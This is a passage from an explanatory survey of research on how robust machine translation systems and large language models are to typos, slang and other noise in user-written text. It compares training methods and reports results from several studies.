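Pairing each post with a cleaned-up version solves part of this problem. *PheMT* (2020) does this for Japanese posts, one phenomenon at a time, so the gap between the two BLEU scores measures the effect of that phenomenon alone. Writing out abbreviated nouns changed the BLEU scores of five models by −0.2 to +0.7 points. The scores were only 10 to 15 either way, so the abbreviations evidently weren't the main reason those posts were hard to translate.

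Robustness scores can also mislead because reference translations differ in how they treat non-standard text. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the instructions given to human translators for four sets of user-written text. Translators for the RoCS-MT set normalised nearly everything, while those for the PFSMB set kept the style and turned *ouiii* into "yesss". The two sets agree on only 5 of 12 kinds of non-standard writing. A model that outputs a plain "yes" therefore loses points on PFSMB, even though it follows the RoCS-MT policy. Nishimwe and colleagues found that large language models scored higher when the prompt contained the instructions that matched the test set, so part of an apparent weakness may be a difference in translation style.

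### Are word swaps the wrong threat?

Random swaps are a poor model of what users do, since nobody writes sentences in which every tenth word is random. The 66% is therefore weak evidence of how a translation service would perform. A defender of embedding perturbation could also object that the test is unfair, because the method trains a model to withstand small changes and these are large and meaningless.

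Embedding perturbation also helps little when the damage is more realistic. On the similar-word test, which uses milder changes, it kept 81% compared with 80% for ordinary training. Results on social-media text are similar, although they concern related methods. Xu, Aw and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations*, collected 2,000 Chinese posts from four regions, with three reference translations each. The table gives BLEU on these posts and on five news test sets.

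| Training | News | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.00 | 22.41 |
| AdvGen | 44.96 | 22.74 |
| Random replacement in source and target | 45.17 | 23.20 |
| Invented words | 46.01 | 24.04 |

The last row is Xu and colleagues' own method, which replaces a tenth of the source words with entries from a list of 10,000 invented words, whose embeddings start out random. It trains an extra layer to undo the effect on the rest of the sentence, and it also perturbs the decoder's input. On social media text, AdvGen, which searches for harmful words, gained 0.33 points, and random replacement gained 0.79. The ordinary model, trained with stronger dropout, also matched AdvGen's published news scores, so AdvGen no longer led on clean text.

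When Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of source noise in their own set-up, invented words improved results nearly twice as much as the others. They suspect that Gaussian noise on the embeddings, similar words and word dropout change the input too little to represent real noisy words, which fits the geometry above. Their evidence is limited because they report the best results on the social-media test sets rather than choosing the model beforehand, and because random replacement did no better than ordinary training on French Reddit comments (25.0 against 25.2).

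Part of the objection still holds, because none of these experiments measures VAT on real typos. A model trained on small embedding shifts should do well against them, but users send text, so this robustness matters only if it carries over to text. The two swap tests give little sign that it does.

### Current models

Peters and Martins asked whether translation models still need special training to cope with typos. They compared four systems on the same test sentences: OPUS, a set of ordinary Transformers that each handle a single language pair; NLLB, an encoder-decoder model for 202 languages; Tower, a large language model tuned for translation; and GPT-3.5, a commercial model from OpenAI. They put typos into 10% to 100% of the source words and fitted a straight line to the drop in COMET, a neural metric trained to agree with human judgments. The slope estimates how many COMET points a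 model would lose if every word contained a typo. The table shows the results for English to French.

| Model | Parameters | Clean COMET | Letters swapped | Letter dropped | Letter doubled | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.23 billion | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
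| GPT-3.5 | Unknown | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

The four systems are about one point apart on clean text, but OPUS loses 16 times as much as GPT-3.5 when letters are swapped. None of the open models was trained for robustness. The differences between these systems are far larger than any gain from adversarial training in the swap tests, although the two kinds of damage aren't directly comparable.

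The slopes describe extreme damage, but at the 2.18% misspelling rate of the Reddit comments, a straight line predicts a loss of about 1.5 points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. Model size doesn't fully explain the gap. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters held up almost as well as the version with 3.3 billion, whereas M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion, degraded nearly as much as OPUS. Peters and Martins do not settle on a cause.

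They confirmed the ranking on a dataset that pairs real social-media posts with manually cleaned copies. From English to German, translations of the raw posts scored lower on an automatic quality estimate than translations of the cleaned ones, by 6.54 points with OPUS, 2.73 with NLLB, 1.74 with Tower and 1.15 with GPT-3.5.

Correcting the source before translation is an alternative to robust training. A neural spelling corrector raised the OPUS model's COMET score by more than 40 points when at least half the words had typos, and lowered it by at most 0.11 points on clean text. The corrector slightly lowered GPT-3.5's scores. On Reddit comments, it lowered every model's score by at least one point, probably because there was little to correct and the corrector introduced errors.

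Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that large language models still lose quality on noisy input. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters on five tasks, including translation. With typos in 10% of the words, the average score across tasks fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. The Qwen models' scores fell by 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest, so they showed no such trend. Adding more worked examples to the prompt improved the scores but didn't narrow the gap between scores on clean and noisy input. For Gemma, translation from English was more robust than translation into English, which suggests that typos do more harm in languages with less training data.

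Results outside translation are similar. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tests question answering in Korean, where a typo can change one letter inside a syllable block, and finds that increasing model size alone doesn't remove the vulnerability to such typos. In Peters and Martins' earlier experiments, swapped letters lowered GPT-3.5's Korean-to-English translation score by 20.89 points, compared with 4 to 7 points in the other language pairs. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) studies event detection in Bangla text and finds that noise lowers the performance of language models less than that of encoder models. Training on noisy transcripts narrowed the gap considerably.

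For translation, the remaining problems seem to lie more in slang than in spelling. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) tests more than 20 models on over 10,000 samples and finds that even large ones may struggle with slang, new words and tone. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* tests the systems entered in the 2025 shared translation task on an updated version of Bawden and Sagot's RoCS-MT set. Adversarial training that makes small changes to embeddings is unlikely to teach a model new words.

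Unlike older translation models, language models also take instructions, which can contain errors. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of errors in the translation prompt while leaving the source text intact. Across six models and three language pairs, spelling errors did the most harm, mainly because the models added unwanted text or answered in the wrong language. The choice among four correctly spelled prompts mattered more than most of the errors.
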